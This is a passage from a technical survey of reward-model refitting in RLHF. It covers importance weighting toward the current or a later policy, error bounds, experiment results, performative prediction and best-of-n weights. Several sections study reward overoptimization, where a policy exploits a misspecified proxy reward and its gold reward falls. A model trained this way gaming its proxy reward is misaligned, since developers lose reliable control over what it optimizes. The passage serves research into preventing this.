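A single round would reach the same policy if it used the average of the m reward models and a temperature m times lower. Moving the reference therefore weakens the KL penalty even if the reward model never changes. If the reward model does change, the final policy depends on an average of several models, which tends to cancel errors they don't share. Ackermann and colleagues cite earlier work in which ensembles of reward models improved training. Both effects would occur even if every weight were 1. Real rounds stop short of the optimum, so the single-round equivalence is only a guide.

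### The error bound and its limits

The method comes with a theorem. Let N be the number of comparisons, W the largest weight and C the largest possible loss on a pair. With probability at least 1 − δ, the weighted fit's loss on the current policy's pairs exceeds the lowest loss available to any model of its type by at most

4W · (complexity) + W · C · √(2 ln(2/δ) / N).

The complexity term measures how well models of this type can fit random labels, and it shrinks as N grows. For a fixed W, the whole bound therefore goes to zero, and in this sense the weighted fit is consistent.

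Whether the bound is useful at a realistic N depends on the size of W. With 278,496 comparisons and δ = 0.05, the square root is about 0.005, so the last term is about half a percent of C if W is close to 1. With the weight of about 17,000 computed earlier for a pair of 100-token responses, the last term is about 87 times C. A model that gives even odds on every pair has a loss of only 0.69, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee for raw weights on long responses.

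Ackermann and colleagues also argue that the ordinary fit is worse than the weighted one. They show that the difference between the two losses on the current policy's pairs is at most the sum of

(a) the ordinary fit's loss on the current policy's pairs, minus its loss on the starting policy's pairs, and

(b) the best current-policy model's loss on the starting policy's pairs, minus its loss on the current policy's pairs.

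They state that both terms are positive, that neither vanishes with unlimited data, and that this demonstrates the benefit of their method. The conclusion doesn't follow, because a difference with a positive upper bound can still be zero, or negative if uneven weights make the weighted fit noisy. The terms need not be positive either, because each compares one model on two distributions and either may be easier. If the current policy's pairs have wider quality gaps than the old ones, their labels are easier to predict and (a) can be negative. With unlimited data the sum can't be negative, but it is zero whenever the same model is best on both distributions.

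The correction can still help. In the straight-line example, the old flat line has an average squared error of 34 on the new inputs, while the best new line has an error of 2. The benefit comes entirely from misspecification, which the bound does not measure.

The comparison of returns has a different weakness. Ackermann and colleagues note that the policy that maximizes the refitted reward gets at least as high a return as the policy that maximizes the old reward, but this is true by definition because they measure both returns with the refitted model. The comparison that matters uses human reward, or gold reward in an experiment, and the policy that maximizes the refitted reward can get a lower return on that measure.

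Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, with gold rewards of 0, 1 and −5. The reward model must be either M, which scores the responses 0, 0.5 and −1, or N, which scores them 0, 1 and 2. If the starting policy produces all three equally often, M has a much lower loss, 0.38 per pair of different responses against 1.34 for N, so the ordinary fit selects M. Policy training then makes C rare, say one response in a thousand. Nearly all of the current policy's pairs of different responses now compare A with B, where N matches the gold rewards exactly and M does not, so the weighted refit selects N. Fully optimizing N leads the policy to C, with a gold reward of −5, whereas fully optimizing M would have led it to B, with a gold reward of 1.

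The refit followed the theory and lowered the loss on the current policy's pairs. It failed because the evidence against C was in pairs that the weights had almost removed. A KL penalty around the current policy would limit the damage, because C is improbable under that policy. Ackermann and colleagues say that their correction removes one cause of inconsistency but does not guarantee convergence to the best policy.

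### What the experiments found

The experiments used a reward model with 8 billion parameters as the gold reward. The starting policy generated 278,496 response pairs, and the researchers labelled each by picking the response with the higher gold score. These labels contain none of the mistakes that human labellers make on close calls. The two tasks were summarizing Reddit posts and answering short chatbot requests from the AlpacaFarm dataset. The outcome was the share of prompts on which the policy's response had a higher gold score than a reference answer from the dataset.

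| Task and policy | Starting policy | Standard training | Three corrected rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 31.6% | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 28.1% | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 27.5% | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot, Pythia 1B | 12.5% | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chatbot, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 39.3% | 66.1% | 69.5% |

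Standard training was PPO, except for the largest model, which used a related method called GRPO. The corrected version beat standard training in every row, and did so again when GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold model as both labeller and judge, with 70.4 percent against 57.0. The size of the gain is less certain. Only the first row averages several runs, and its three runs had standard deviations of 2.7 points for PPO and 1.7 for the corrected method, so single-run gains of about 3 points on the chatbot task could be chance. The 28-point gain for Pythia 2.8B comes largely from a weak baseline, since PPO did worse with that model than with the smaller one. PPO also reached a higher gold score with a weaker KL penalty than the one in these comparisons, but the researchers had not tuned the penalty for their own method and left it unchanged for both.

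Further runs with Pythia 1B on summarization tested the parts of the method separately. Standard PPO won 59.6 percent of comparisons. Resetting the value function and optimizer alone gave 60.0 percent. Moving the KL reference while keeping the first reward model gave 67.5 percent. The full method gave 68.6 percent with two rounds and 71.7 percent with three. Moving the KL reference alone thus gave 7.9 of the 12.1 points that the three-round method gained over standard PPO. ProRL, a method from the same year, moves the reference in the same way without refitting any reward model.

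The refit therefore accounts for 4.2 points if the run with the moved reference is comparable to three rounds, and for 1.1 points if it is comparable to two. Each figure comes from one run per setting. The standard method's win rate with Pythia 1B ranged from 59.6 to 64.4 percent across experiments, so even the larger figure is weak evidence.

A weaker KL penalty did not explain the whole gain. Ackermann and colleagues trained ordinary PPO with five penalty strengths, from 0.05 down to 0.001, and none reached the corrected method's gold score. More rounds helped for a while, with results of 74.4 percent after four and 74.9 percent after five.

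Among refit intervals of 10,000, 25,000, 50,000 and 100,000 responses, longer ones gave a higher final gold score and more gold reward for the same KL divergence. This is surprising, since frequent refits should help if the reward model goes stale as the policy moves. The researchers suspect the value function, whose error stays high for roughly the first 20,000 responses after each reset. With refits every 10,000 responses, the policy would always be learning from a poor value estimate. Because this explanation is plausible, the experiment can't show how much a stale reward model harms training, including the harm from the lag between refitting a reward model for one policy and using it to train the next.

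### What the weights targeted

All the language-model results above come from modified weights. If r is the probability of a pair under the current policy divided by its probability under the starting policy, the weight was

w = (r / (0.9 + 0.1 r))^0.001.

The mixture in the denominator caps the fraction at 10. The exponent then shrinks every difference between weights, which researchers call flattening or tempering. A pair that became infinitely more likely has a weight of 10^0.001, or about 1.002. A pair whose log-probability fell by 100 nats has r = e⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. The raw weight would have effectively removed this pair from the data, but its tempered weight is about 0.905. If no pair fell by more than 100 nats, the effective sample size is at least 99.7 percent of the dataset.

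Tempering changes the target distribution. If we ignore the mixture, multiplying the starting probability p by (q/p)^η gives a distribution proportional to p^(1−η) · q^η, which lies between the starting policy p and the current policy q. If q is a tilted policy with temperature τ, the tempered target is a tilted policy with temperature τ/η, so η = 0.001 raises the temperature a thousandfold.

In the running example, a current policy with a mean gold reward of 2 gives a tempered target with a mean of 0.002. The exponent of 0.2 in the superconductor experiment would give a mean of 0.4. In the straight-line example, moving the inputs to a mean of 2 changes the best slope from 0 to 4, but moving them to the tempered mean of 0.002 changes it only to 0.004. The language-model experiments therefore, in effect, refit the reward model on the starting policy's distribution.

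Ackermann and colleagues justify an exponent of 0.001 by saying that a chatbot response has 106 tokens, so the exponent roughly gives the geometric mean of the tokens' probability ratios. But a pair has 212 tokens, so the geometric mean needs an exponent of 1/212, or about 0.0047. An exponent of 0.001 corresponds to a mean over 1,000 tokens. With 0.0047, the pair whose log-probability fell by 100 nats would have a weight of about 0.62.

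They also tried larger exponents on summaries, without the mixture. The win rates after two rounds were 74.3 percent for an exponent of 0.001, 70.0 for 0.003, 74.3 for 0.01 and 72.2 for 0.03, against 64.4 for PPO. At the largest exponent, the weights do differ a great deal. A pair that fell by 100 nats has a weight of 0.05, and one that rose by 100 nats has a weight of 20. Yet the win rate doesn't improve as the target moves toward the current policy, and it doesn't clearly get worse either. Perhaps the weights hardly matter for this reward model, or perhaps a better target and noisier weights cancel out. There was only one run per exponent, which isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

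The published tables contain no run that combines the moved reference and the reset with a refit in which every weight equals 1. Such a run would have shown how much the weighting contributed. The run with an exponent of 0.001, the lowest tested, is close to this control, and it did as well as any other. The run that moves the KL reference keeps its first reward model. The version that Ackermann and colleagues presented at COLM 2025 has the same comparisons. The experiments therefore support training in rounds with a moving reference and fresh reward models, but they provide little evidence about which distribution a reward model should be weighted toward.

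Only a small demonstration used the full weights. Its actions were points in a square, the true reward was a bumpy surface, and the reward model was a network with four hidden units, far too small to fit that surface. Under standard training, the reward model ranked the current policy's actions less and less accurately, and the true reward rose and then fell. Refitting with the full weights every 200,000 samples restored the accuracy, and the policy came close to the optimum within three rounds. This is direct evidence that a current-policy target can work for a badly misspecified model with simple, two-dimensional actions. This demonstration and the one-dimensional autofocusing experiment are the clearest support for the target, but neither involves text.

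### Reaching the current policy without ratios

Several methods adapt a reward model, or the training data, to the current policy without dividing one probability by another. Weighted preference optimization (Zhou and colleagues, 2024) trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. In its simplest form, it weights each response by its probability under the current policy. Ackermann and colleagues point out that this weight is correct only if the starting policy gave every response the same probability. Otherwise, the implied target is proportional to the product of the two policies' probabilities. For example, if rewards are normal with mean 0 under the starting policy and mean 2 under the current policy, both with variance 1, the target has mean 1 and variance one half. In their tests, the weighted method beat its unweighted version in three of six settings.

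*Solving the Inverse Alignment Problem for Efficient RLHF* (Krishna and Sahoo, 2024) selects old comparisons that resemble the current policy's output. It defines the inverse alignment problem as finding the best reward model for a fixed policy and a fixed set of comparisons. The method pauses training, generates a response from the current policy to each old prompt, and uses a separate network to measure how similar in style the new response is to the two old ones. It keeps 2,000 of about 75,000 comparisons and trains the reward model on those. This amounts to giving each comparison a weight of 0 or 1, based on similarity instead of a probability ratio.

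They tested four versions of the filter on GPT-2 medium, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge. Against a policy whose reward model had seen 2,000 random comparisons, the filtered versions won 50 to 56 percent of 1,000 prompts after one round. Both sides had the same amount of data, so this is a fair test of selection, but it shows a small advantage at best because the sampling error is about 1.6 points. After a second round, with another 2,000 selected comparisons, the filtered versions won 53 to 59 percent. Against a policy whose reward model had seen 75,000 random comparisons, all four versions lost after one round, and two won 55 percent after two. The ranking of the filters is unstable, since the version that did best against the 2,000-comparison baseline won only 41 percent against the 75,000-comparison one.

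Other researchers draw new responses from the current policy and look for a substitute for human labels. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2024) retrains the reward model on both the human comparisons and samples from the policy. In one variant, the model learns a robust internal representation of the samples without any labels, and the other variant creates synthetic comparisons. In Ackermann and colleagues' reimplementation, the policy writes ten answers to a prompt, a separate model groups the answers that agree in meaning, and an answer from the largest group counts as better than one from a smaller group. The target is the current policy itself, but the synthetic labels rest on the assumption that the policy's most common answer is its best.

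Lang and colleagues report that their approach beat earlier methods on three benchmarks. The reimplementation averaged 57.1 percent on summaries with Pythia 1B, below PPO's 62.9, with a standard deviation of 9.7 points between runs. It slightly beat PPO on the chatbot task with the same model.

*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) uses new samples without labels. Its method, DIAL, trains the reward model on labelled comparisons from one domain while a second network, the critic, learns to distinguish the reward model's internal representations of that domain from its representations of unlabelled target text. The reward model learns to make the two sets of representations indistinguishable. The paper's theorem bounds the error on the target by the error on the labelled domain plus a term proportional to the distance between the two distributions.

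The experiments covered four fixed shifts, such as from English to Korean, Thai and Chinese, where average accuracy rose from 62.1 to 66.1 percent. None of the targets was a policy in training, a case where the method has a specific problem. The reward model's score is a linear function of its internal representation, so if the representations of the starting and current policies' responses had identical distributions, their scores would too. The scores then could not show that the current policy had improved. This problem matters much less for a change of language, because translating a text doesn't make it a better answer.

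In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) feed the policy's internal activations into the reward model so that its scores can respond to changes in the policy. Their method, R2M, updates only the scoring head and the small component that reads those activations, so each update takes little enough compute to run constantly. For each prompt, the response the reward model scores highest becomes the preferred one in a training pair, and the one it scores lowest becomes the rejected one. Responses became more alike late in training and their scores bunched together, so R2M adds a loss term that widens the gaps between scores.

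This experiment includes a control that updates the reward model without the new information. On the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a frozen reward model gave a length-adjusted win rate of 28.4 percent. The control, which updates only the scoring head on its own past judgements, gave 31.0 percent, and the full method gave 34.5. On summaries, the control did worse than the frozen model, with 66.9 percent against 75.3, while the full method reached 81.6.

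Huang and colleagues conclude that the policy's activations carry useful information. But these updates use no human or gold labels. If the reward model gives a bad response the highest score, the update treats that response as a good example and reinforces the error. *The Flip Side of RLHF* describes a related method that turns the reward model's own scores on new responses into training data. It compares each score with a learned baseline for the prompt and discards ambiguous cases, which leaves fewer doubtful labels but can't correct a confident mistake.

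The methods also differ in how often they move the target:

| Method | Link to the current policy | Source of labels | When the target moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autofocusing (Fannjiang and Listgarten) | Density ratios, to the power 0.2 in the main experiment | Original measurements | After every search step |
| Off-policy corrected reward modeling (Ackermann and colleagues) | Probability ratios, to the power 0.001 | Original comparisons | After every 100,000 sampled responses |
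| Filtered fine-tuning (Krishna and Sahoo) | Similarity in style | Original comparisons | Before each of two training epochs |
| Reward learning on policy (Lang and colleagues) | New samples | Original comparisons, plus synthetic ones in one variant | Once, after a first stage of policy training |
| DIAL (Wu and Choudhury) | None in the tests, which used fixed domains | Original comparisons | Never during policy training |
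| R2M (Huang and colleagues) | New samples and the policy's activations | The reward model's own scores | At every training step |

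## Correcting toward the policy that further training will produce

Off-policy corrected reward modeling refits the reward model for the policy at the start of a round and uses it until the round ends. Because the policy keeps changing, the reward model lags behind the policy it scores. The lag is greatest at the end of the round, when the policy is closest to the one that developers will keep. Weights calculated for the later policy would remove the lag, but that policy does not exist yet when developers need the weights.

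### How the lag misleads training

Let x be a property of a response, such as its length, and suppose that labellers prefer more of it up to a point. The gold reward is −(x − 3)²/2, which peaks at x = 3. Under the starting policy x is standard normal, and the reward model must be linear in x. If the responses used to fit the reward model have mean m, the best-fitting line has slope 3 − m. Training against a line of slope w, with a KL penalty of temperature τ, moves the mean of x from 0 to w/τ.

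With τ = 2, a reward model fitted on the starting policy's responses has slope 3, and training against it moves the mean to 1.5. This overshoots the mean of 1, which gives the best trade-off between gold reward and penalty. At a mean of 1.5, the best slope would be 1.5, half the reward model's slope. Weighting the fit toward a mean of 1 would have given a slope of 2, and training would have stopped at exactly 1.

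Training with a penalty ends where the gradient of the average score equals the gradient of the penalty. Under the conditions given earlier, a reward model fit on a policy's own responses gives the same gradient as the gold reward at that policy. Fitting for the current policy therefore gives the right next step, and fitting for the policy at the end of training gives the right stopping point. For real reward models this holds only approximately, and the stopping point could also be a poor local optimum.

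The lag has little measured support, since Ackermann and colleagues got better results from longer rounds, though perhaps for an unrelated reason.

### Naming a policy that does not exist yet

If training uses a KL penalty and runs to its optimum, the later policy has a closed form, the tilted policy. A response's weight is then exp(R(a)/τ)/Z, where Z is the average of exp(R/τ) over the starting policy's responses to that prompt. A pair's weight is

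w = exp((R(a) + R(b)) / τ) / Z².

Developers can compute the weight without token probabilities. They need the normalizer Z because the Bradley-Terry loss leaves an arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores, and only dividing by Z removes it. Additional unlabeled samples from the starting policy are enough to estimate Z.

In the running example with a perfect reward model, write s for 1/τ. Tilting multiplies the standard normal density by exp(sx), and since

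−x²/2 + sx = −(x − s)²/2 + s²/2,

the result is a normal distribution with the same spread and a mean of s. The tilt raises the mean gold reward by s at a cost of s²/2 nats. Suppose the current policy has s = 1 and the next round will add 0.5. The later policy is then 0.125 nats from the current one and 1.125 nats from the starting one. A response with a gold reward of 2 has a weight of 4.5 if the target is the current policy and 6.5 if it is the later one.

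Real training runs don't end at the policy the formula predicts. In *PoEM*, Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026) trained policies on many different rewards and found that some training recipes discard the reward's scale, so those policies moved about equally far from the starting policy whatever the reward was. Developers should therefore set τ in the formula from the distance that earlier runs covered, since the configured penalty may not predict that distance.

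*PoEM* mainly aims to predict the outcome of reinforcement learning on a new reward, using policies already trained on other rewards. For each old policy, the method computes the log of the ratio between that policy's probability of a response and the starting policy's. It centers these log-ratios and the new reward's scores within each prompt, regresses the scores on the log-ratios, and uses the coefficients to combine the old policies. Coverage, the share of the scores' variance that the regression explains on held-out samples, indicates in advance whether the old policies suffice. The method can work even when the new reward isn't a combination of the old ones. Across 20 policies trained on programmatic rewards such as formality and vocabulary diversity, the log-ratios varied along about half as many directions as the rewards did.

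Hamidieh and colleagues used the prediction to generate text, not to refit a reward model. But dividing the exponential of the combined log-ratios by its average for the prompt gives an importance weight, so a laboratory that keeps its old policies could get weights for the later policy with little compute. This use is a conjecture.

A trial run makes no assumption about where training stops:

1. Save the policy and train a throwaway copy of it against the present reward model for the full length of the round.
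2. Compute the probability of every old response under the copy and under the starting policy.
3. Refit the reward model with the resulting weights.
4. Discard the copy and train the saved policy against the refitted model.

The procedure roughly doubles the amount of policy training, and its weights vary as much as any others computed from token probabilities. It is also untested. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested the closest method. In each of four rounds, the latest policy generated new pairs of responses, a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled them, and the researchers trained a new reward model. They then continued training from either the latest policy or the original one. When they restarted from the original, the previous policy served only to show where the reward model needed to be accurate.

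Restarting was the most robust choice. Policies that continued from the latest checkpoint overoptimized again in the second round and did not recover, and their average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the last two rounds. But Wolf and colleagues collected fresh labels in every round, so the result supports looking ahead with new data but does not show whether reweighted old labels would do the same. Their comparison of datasets is more directly relevant to the choice of target. With the number of comparisons held constant, a mixture from all rounds did slightly better than the newest round alone. Keeping all the data did better still, though that dataset was also larger.

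### What theory says about exponential weights

Higuchi and colleagues analyze exponential weights in a setting simple enough for proofs. Each input x represents a prompt and response together, and consists of d independent standard normal numbers. The true reward is f(θ · x), where θ is a hidden direction and f is a polynomial with a finite maximum. This is a single-index model, meaning that the reward depends on x only through one weighted sum of its entries. Each label y is the true reward plus random noise from a fixed interval. The reward model is a neural network with one hidden layer, and each hidden neuron responds to x along its own direction.

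The first stage of the fit trains the hidden layer on examples weighted by exp(y/τ₁) until a constant share of its neurons point along θ. The second stage freezes the hidden layer and fits the output layer by weighted ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large coefficients) at another temperature, τ₂. The final policy tilts the starting distribution by the learned reward, also at τ₂.

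The weights help the first stage find θ. For example, under a normal distribution f(z) = −z⁴ + 6z² − 3 has no linear, quadratic or cubic trend, so an unweighted fit by gradient steps has only a faint fourth-degree signal and needs on the order of d³ examples. The exponential weight brings in the square of the label, which does have a quadratic trend, and this reduces the number of examples to the order of dτ₁². A high τ₁ therefore slows learning, because it makes the weights nearly equal. A very low τ₁ makes the network concentrate on a few misleading examples before it has found θ. Higuchi and colleagues prove that the safe minimum for τ₁ does not grow with d, whereas in earlier analyses it did. Once the network has its features, τ₂ can be lower. This suggests refitting language models with mild weights first and sharper ones later, though nobody has proved or measured this for them.

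They judge the result by a value gap. This is the mean true reward of the ideal tilted policy at a chosen temperature, minus that of the policy built from the learned reward at τ₂. Some of the gap comes from a mismatch in temperature. If f has an ordinary rounded peak, a tilted policy's mean reward falls short of the peak by about half the temperature, so using 0.2 in place of 0.1 costs about 0.05. A smaller term comes from ignoring extreme inputs, which the proof requires. The rest is learning error, which is at most

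(2M / τ₂) · D · (root-mean-square error of the learned reward on the weighted data, apart from a constant).

M is the largest absolute value of the true reward. D measures coverage and is large when the weighted data rarely include inputs that lie between the ideal policy and the learned one.

When the weights come from labels, the peak is rounded and D is held fixed, halving τ₂ multiplies the part of the bound due to limited data by 2.6. That part is inversely proportional to the fourth root of the number of examples, so keeping it constant requires 45 times as many examples.

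Weights from a frozen proxy, exp(r₀(x)/τ₂), have a worse bound. Tilting by the true reward narrows the data along one direction, because the true reward varies only along that direction. A proxy can have peaks along every direction that the neurons use, so tilting by it may narrow the data along all of them. With ten such directions, halving τ₂ multiplies the limited-data part of the bound by 11 in the worst case, and keeping that part constant takes about 16,000 times as many examples. If the proxy has a smooth, rounded peak, it takes 512 times as many.

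Higuchi and colleagues call a temperature admissible when the learning part of the bound stays below a chosen tolerance, and they recommend the admissible temperature with the smallest remaining loss. An imperfect proxy can shrink the range of admissible temperatures. If label weights allow temperatures down to 0.1, for example, worst-case proxy weights with ten directions allow them only down to about 0.4, ignoring constants and differences in coverage.

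These are upper bounds, and the actual values may be far lower. The exponents also don't depend on how good the proxy is. In the theorem, the frozen proxy is the network's initial output layer, whose coefficients have random signs, and a proxy's quality matters only through D. Higuchi and colleagues suggest a more realistic version that updates the proxy and its weights after each block of data, but their argument covers each block separately, with the proxy fixed.

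Label weights also require a numerical score for each response, which a comparison does not provide, and they favor examples whose noise happened to be positive. In Higuchi and colleagues' model, the noise has the same distribution for every response, so this adds the same constant to every fitted reward and does no harm. If the noise is normal with a standard deviation that varies by type of response, weighting by exp(y/τ) raises the fitted reward by the variance divided by τ. The increase is then largest for the types that labellers find hardest to judge. At a temperature of 0.5, a type with a standard deviation of 1 gains 2 points and a type with a standard deviation of 0.5 gains 0.5 points.

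### The target depends on the model being fitted

The later policy depends on the reward model it is trained against. If developers predict that policy from the old reward model and then refit the reward model, further training will produce a different policy, so they will have reweighted the data for a policy that never arises. They can repeat the prediction and refitting, but the process may not converge.

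Both outcomes occur with the straight-line reward model. Weighting for a mean of m gives a slope of 3 − m, and training from the start then gives a mean of (3 − m)/τ. With τ = 2, successive rounds give means of 1.5, 0.75, 1.125 and 0.94, which converge to the correct value of 1. With τ = 1, the means alternate between 3 and 0 forever. With τ = 0.5, they diverge, starting with 6, −6 and 18, although the best policy has a mean of 2.

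*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020) develops a general theory of this problem, in which deploying a model changes the data it has to predict. A model is performatively stable if it has the lowest loss on the data that its own deployment produces, so retraining on that data would not change it. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss when each model is evaluated on the data that its own deployment would produce. A stable model and an optimal model can differ.

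Wolf and colleagues apply these definitions to reward models, where "deployment" means training a policy. Stability is the useful property here because a stable reward model is already the best fit for the policy it leads to, which is the condition for stopping at the right point in the straight-line example. Performative optimality would be a strange target, since the goal is only to minimize prediction loss, regardless of the policy's quality. A reward model could achieve a low loss by leading the policy to write a mix of excellent answers and nonsense, because pairs with one of each are easy to rank.

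The main convergence theorem covers repeated retraining, where each model is trained on the data that the last one produced. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) states its three conditions. The loss must be strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward by at least γ in every direction of the parameters. Its gradient must change by at most L per unit change in the parameters or the data. The data distribution must move by at most ε per unit change in the parameters. If ε < γ/L, retraining converges to a unique stable model, and the distance to that model shrinks by at least a constant factor each round. If any condition fails, the theorem does not guarantee convergence. The theorem does not require that the model can represent the truth, as the survey *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) points out, so it can apply to misspecified reward models.

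Large neural reward models do not have strongly convex losses. The Bradley-Terry loss is convex in the final linear layer, though, so refitting only that layer with a penalty on large coefficients gives a strongly convex loss.

Whether the condition on ε holds depends on the optimizer. Wolf and colleagues argue that policy training generally violates it, because a small change in the reward model can greatly change the best policy. A KL penalty limits how much the policy changes. If no score changes by more than δ, no response's probability under the tilted policy at temperature τ changes by more than a factor of exp(2δ/τ). For a δ of 0.1, the factor is 1.5 at a temperature of 0.5 and 55 at 0.05. Wolf and colleagues used a penalty coefficient of 0.0001, at which the bound places no practical limit on the change.

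Without a penalty, a stable model may not exist. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) describes a case where the data change abruptly when a prediction crosses a threshold, and retraining alternates between two models forever. The earlier example with responses A, B and C and reward models M and N can behave the same way. Once the refit selects N and the policy produces C, pairs that contain C become common again, and the next refit selects M again.

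Keeping some of the old target is one way to break this cycle. If half the weight stays on the starting policy's pairs, the average loss after training on M is about 0.50 for M and 0.96 for N, so the refit keeps M and the policy keeps writing B, the best response. The slight advantage of mixed data in Wolf and colleagues' experiment fits this pattern. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) gives some theoretical support, since retraining on data from the last two models converges for a somewhat wider class of problems than retraining on data from only the latest one.

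### Who moves first

Leader-follower games, also called Stackelberg games, are another way to handle the circularity. The leader commits to a choice while taking into account how the follower will respond, whereas the game behind autofocused oracles has no leader.

Correcting toward the policy that further training will produce treats the reward model as the leader and the policy as the follower. *PARL* (2023) formulates training from human feedback this way, designing the reward at the upper level and training the policy on it at the lower level. It stresses that the upper level's data depend on the policy the lower level produces, a dependence that standard two-level methods do not account for.

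Most later work makes the policy the leader. The survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) lists several such methods, including STA-RLHF, in which the reward model follows the language model. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) derives what a leading policy should maximize. Ordinary training follows the gradient of the present score, but a policy that anticipates the next refit also has a steering term, which is its influence on the reward model's future parameters. Adding that term is equivalent to training on a corrected score. In a simplified version with squared error, the correction lowers a response's score in proportion to how much the reward model overestimates it, and raises the score where the model underestimates it.

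The steering term was studied for reward models refit on fresh labels. With unlimited data, however, an importance-weighted loss equals the loss on the policy's own responses, so the term exists for reweighted models too. One can therefore keep fitting the reward model to the current policy and use the term to correct the policy's objective for the next refit, instead of changing the target distribution.

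Gauthier and colleagues tested the correction on a 1-billion-parameter language model over 500 rounds, with another language model as the source of preferences. The first version consulted that source while choosing among candidate responses. It beat standard training in 63 percent of non-tied comparisons, but it used information that no real run would have. The practical version uses the change between two successive reward models to estimate the size of the overestimate. It won 242 comparisons, lost 201 and tied 374, a small advantage. In smaller experiments, standard training was most likely to collapse when the reward model was too simple to represent the true reward, which agrees with the view that misspecification drives the problem.

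The available guarantees cover different parts of the problem:

| Source | What converges | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Perdomo and colleagues | Repeated retraining, to a stable model | Strongly convex, smooth loss and data that respond weakly to the model |
| Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning* | Repeated policy optimization, to a stable policy | A regularized objective and conditions on how the environment reacts |
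| *Self-Play with Adversarial Critic* (2024) | A leader-follower method for fixed comparisons, to the optimal policy | Data that cover the optimal policy |
| Higuchi and colleagues | One refit with fixed weights, with a bounded value gap | Normal inputs, one relevant direction and a frozen proxy |

Mandal and colleagues' result comes closest to covering the full loop, since a reward model refitted as the policy changes is an environment that reacts to the policy. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that Mandal and colleagues' stable policy can be suboptimal and proposes a different method for reaching the best policy. None of the four results covers a large neural reward model that developers refit repeatedly on reweighted comparisons.

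### When the proxy's errors enter the weights

Predicting the later policy from the proxy carries the proxy's mistakes into the weights, and the effect depends on the direction of the mistake. If the proxy overestimates some type of response, the tilt gives that type more weight, so the labels that contradict the proxy count for more in the refit. This helps correct the mistake as long as such responses are in the data. If the proxy underestimates a type, the tilt downweights the evidence that would have corrected it. At a temperature of one half, a type with a gold reward of 2 and a proxy score of 0 gets a weight about 55 times too small.

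The same happens when the proxy contains noise. Suppose the proxy score in the running example is 0.8 times the gold reward plus 0.6 times an irrelevant, standard normal feature. A tilt of strength 2 still gives a KL divergence of 2 nats, but it moves the mean gold reward to only 1.6 and the mean of the irrelevant feature to 1.2. The tilted distribution correctly predicts where the proxy will lead the policy but is wrong about where a good policy would be, and the regret bound needs the reward model to be accurate in both places.

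A smaller tilt reduces the distortion. An error of half a point changes a response's weight by a factor of 2.7 at strength 2 and 1.1 at strength 0.2. Small updates also make the loop more stable. In the straight-line example, full retraining diverges at τ = 0.5. Moving the policy's mean halfway to its new optimum in each round instead gives means of 3, 1.5, 2.25 and 1.875, which converge to the correct value of 2.

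A KL limit sets the size of the tilt regardless of the reward's scale. For a small tilt, the KL divergence from the current policy is about s²/2 times the variance of the proxy's scores. With a variance of 1 and a limit of 0.1 nats, s is about 0.45. The probability of any set of responses then changes by at most 0.22, so a limited forecast cannot be very wrong about common responses. The limit also reduces the effect of rare responses, so the one-in-a-million response with a score of 8, which took 55 percent of an earlier tilted policy, rises to only about one in 30,000. The training run needs the same limit, or the policy will leave the region that the weights cover.

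Developers can also use the current policy as the target. Its probabilities can be measured, so refitting for it requires no forecast, and the only extra error is the lag, which short rounds keep small. In the straight-line example, a policy with a mean of 1 that is about to move to 1.1 needs a slope of 2 now and 1.9 at the end of the round. Looking ahead therefore matters most when the policy is about to move far, which is also when a forecast from the old proxy is least reliable. With the exponent of 0.001 that Ackermann and colleagues used, the choice between the two targets would hardly have changed the weights.

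## Correcting toward best-of-n samples or the highest-scoring tail

Developers who weight for a later policy have to guess how far training will go, but the starting policy, the reward model's ranking and n fully determine the best-of-n distribution. They can therefore calculate the best-of-n weights before selecting any responses. As n grows, these weights concentrate on higher scores, so the highest-scoring tail is the limit of best-of-n.

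### The weights and their limit

The density factor that came with the running example is also the importance weight for best-of-n. For a response at score quantile u (the share of responses to the prompt that score below it), the other n − 1 draws must all score lower and any of the n can win, so

w(u) = n · uⁿ⁻¹.

At n = 16, a response at the median has a weight of 0.0005, one at the 83rd percentile has a weight of 1, and the top response has a weight of 16. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact formula for a model that may produce the same response twice. Best-of-n returns a response with probability Hⁿ − Lⁿ, where H is the share of responses that score the same or lower and L is the share that score strictly lower. The weight is this probability divided by the starting probability, H − L, and it never exceeds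 n.

The KL divergence given earlier, log n − (n − 1)/n, is the average of log w(u) over the winning samples, for which log u averages −1/n. It rises from 1.84 nats at n = 16 to 5.9 at n = 1,000. Beirami and colleagues show that the formula is only an upper bound, because identical responses tie. If a prompt has only two equally likely answers, the true divergence is at most log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n is. The formula overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely response. With n = 16 and no response more likely than one in 10,000, the error is below 0.05 nats. The formula is therefore safe to use for long answers but not for one-word answers.

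The divergence is much larger in the opposite direction, from best-of-n back to the starting policy. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) gives it as n − 1 − log n, which is 12.2 nats at n = 16. It is larger because best-of-n almost never returns a response from the lower-scoring half, so the weights there are near zero.

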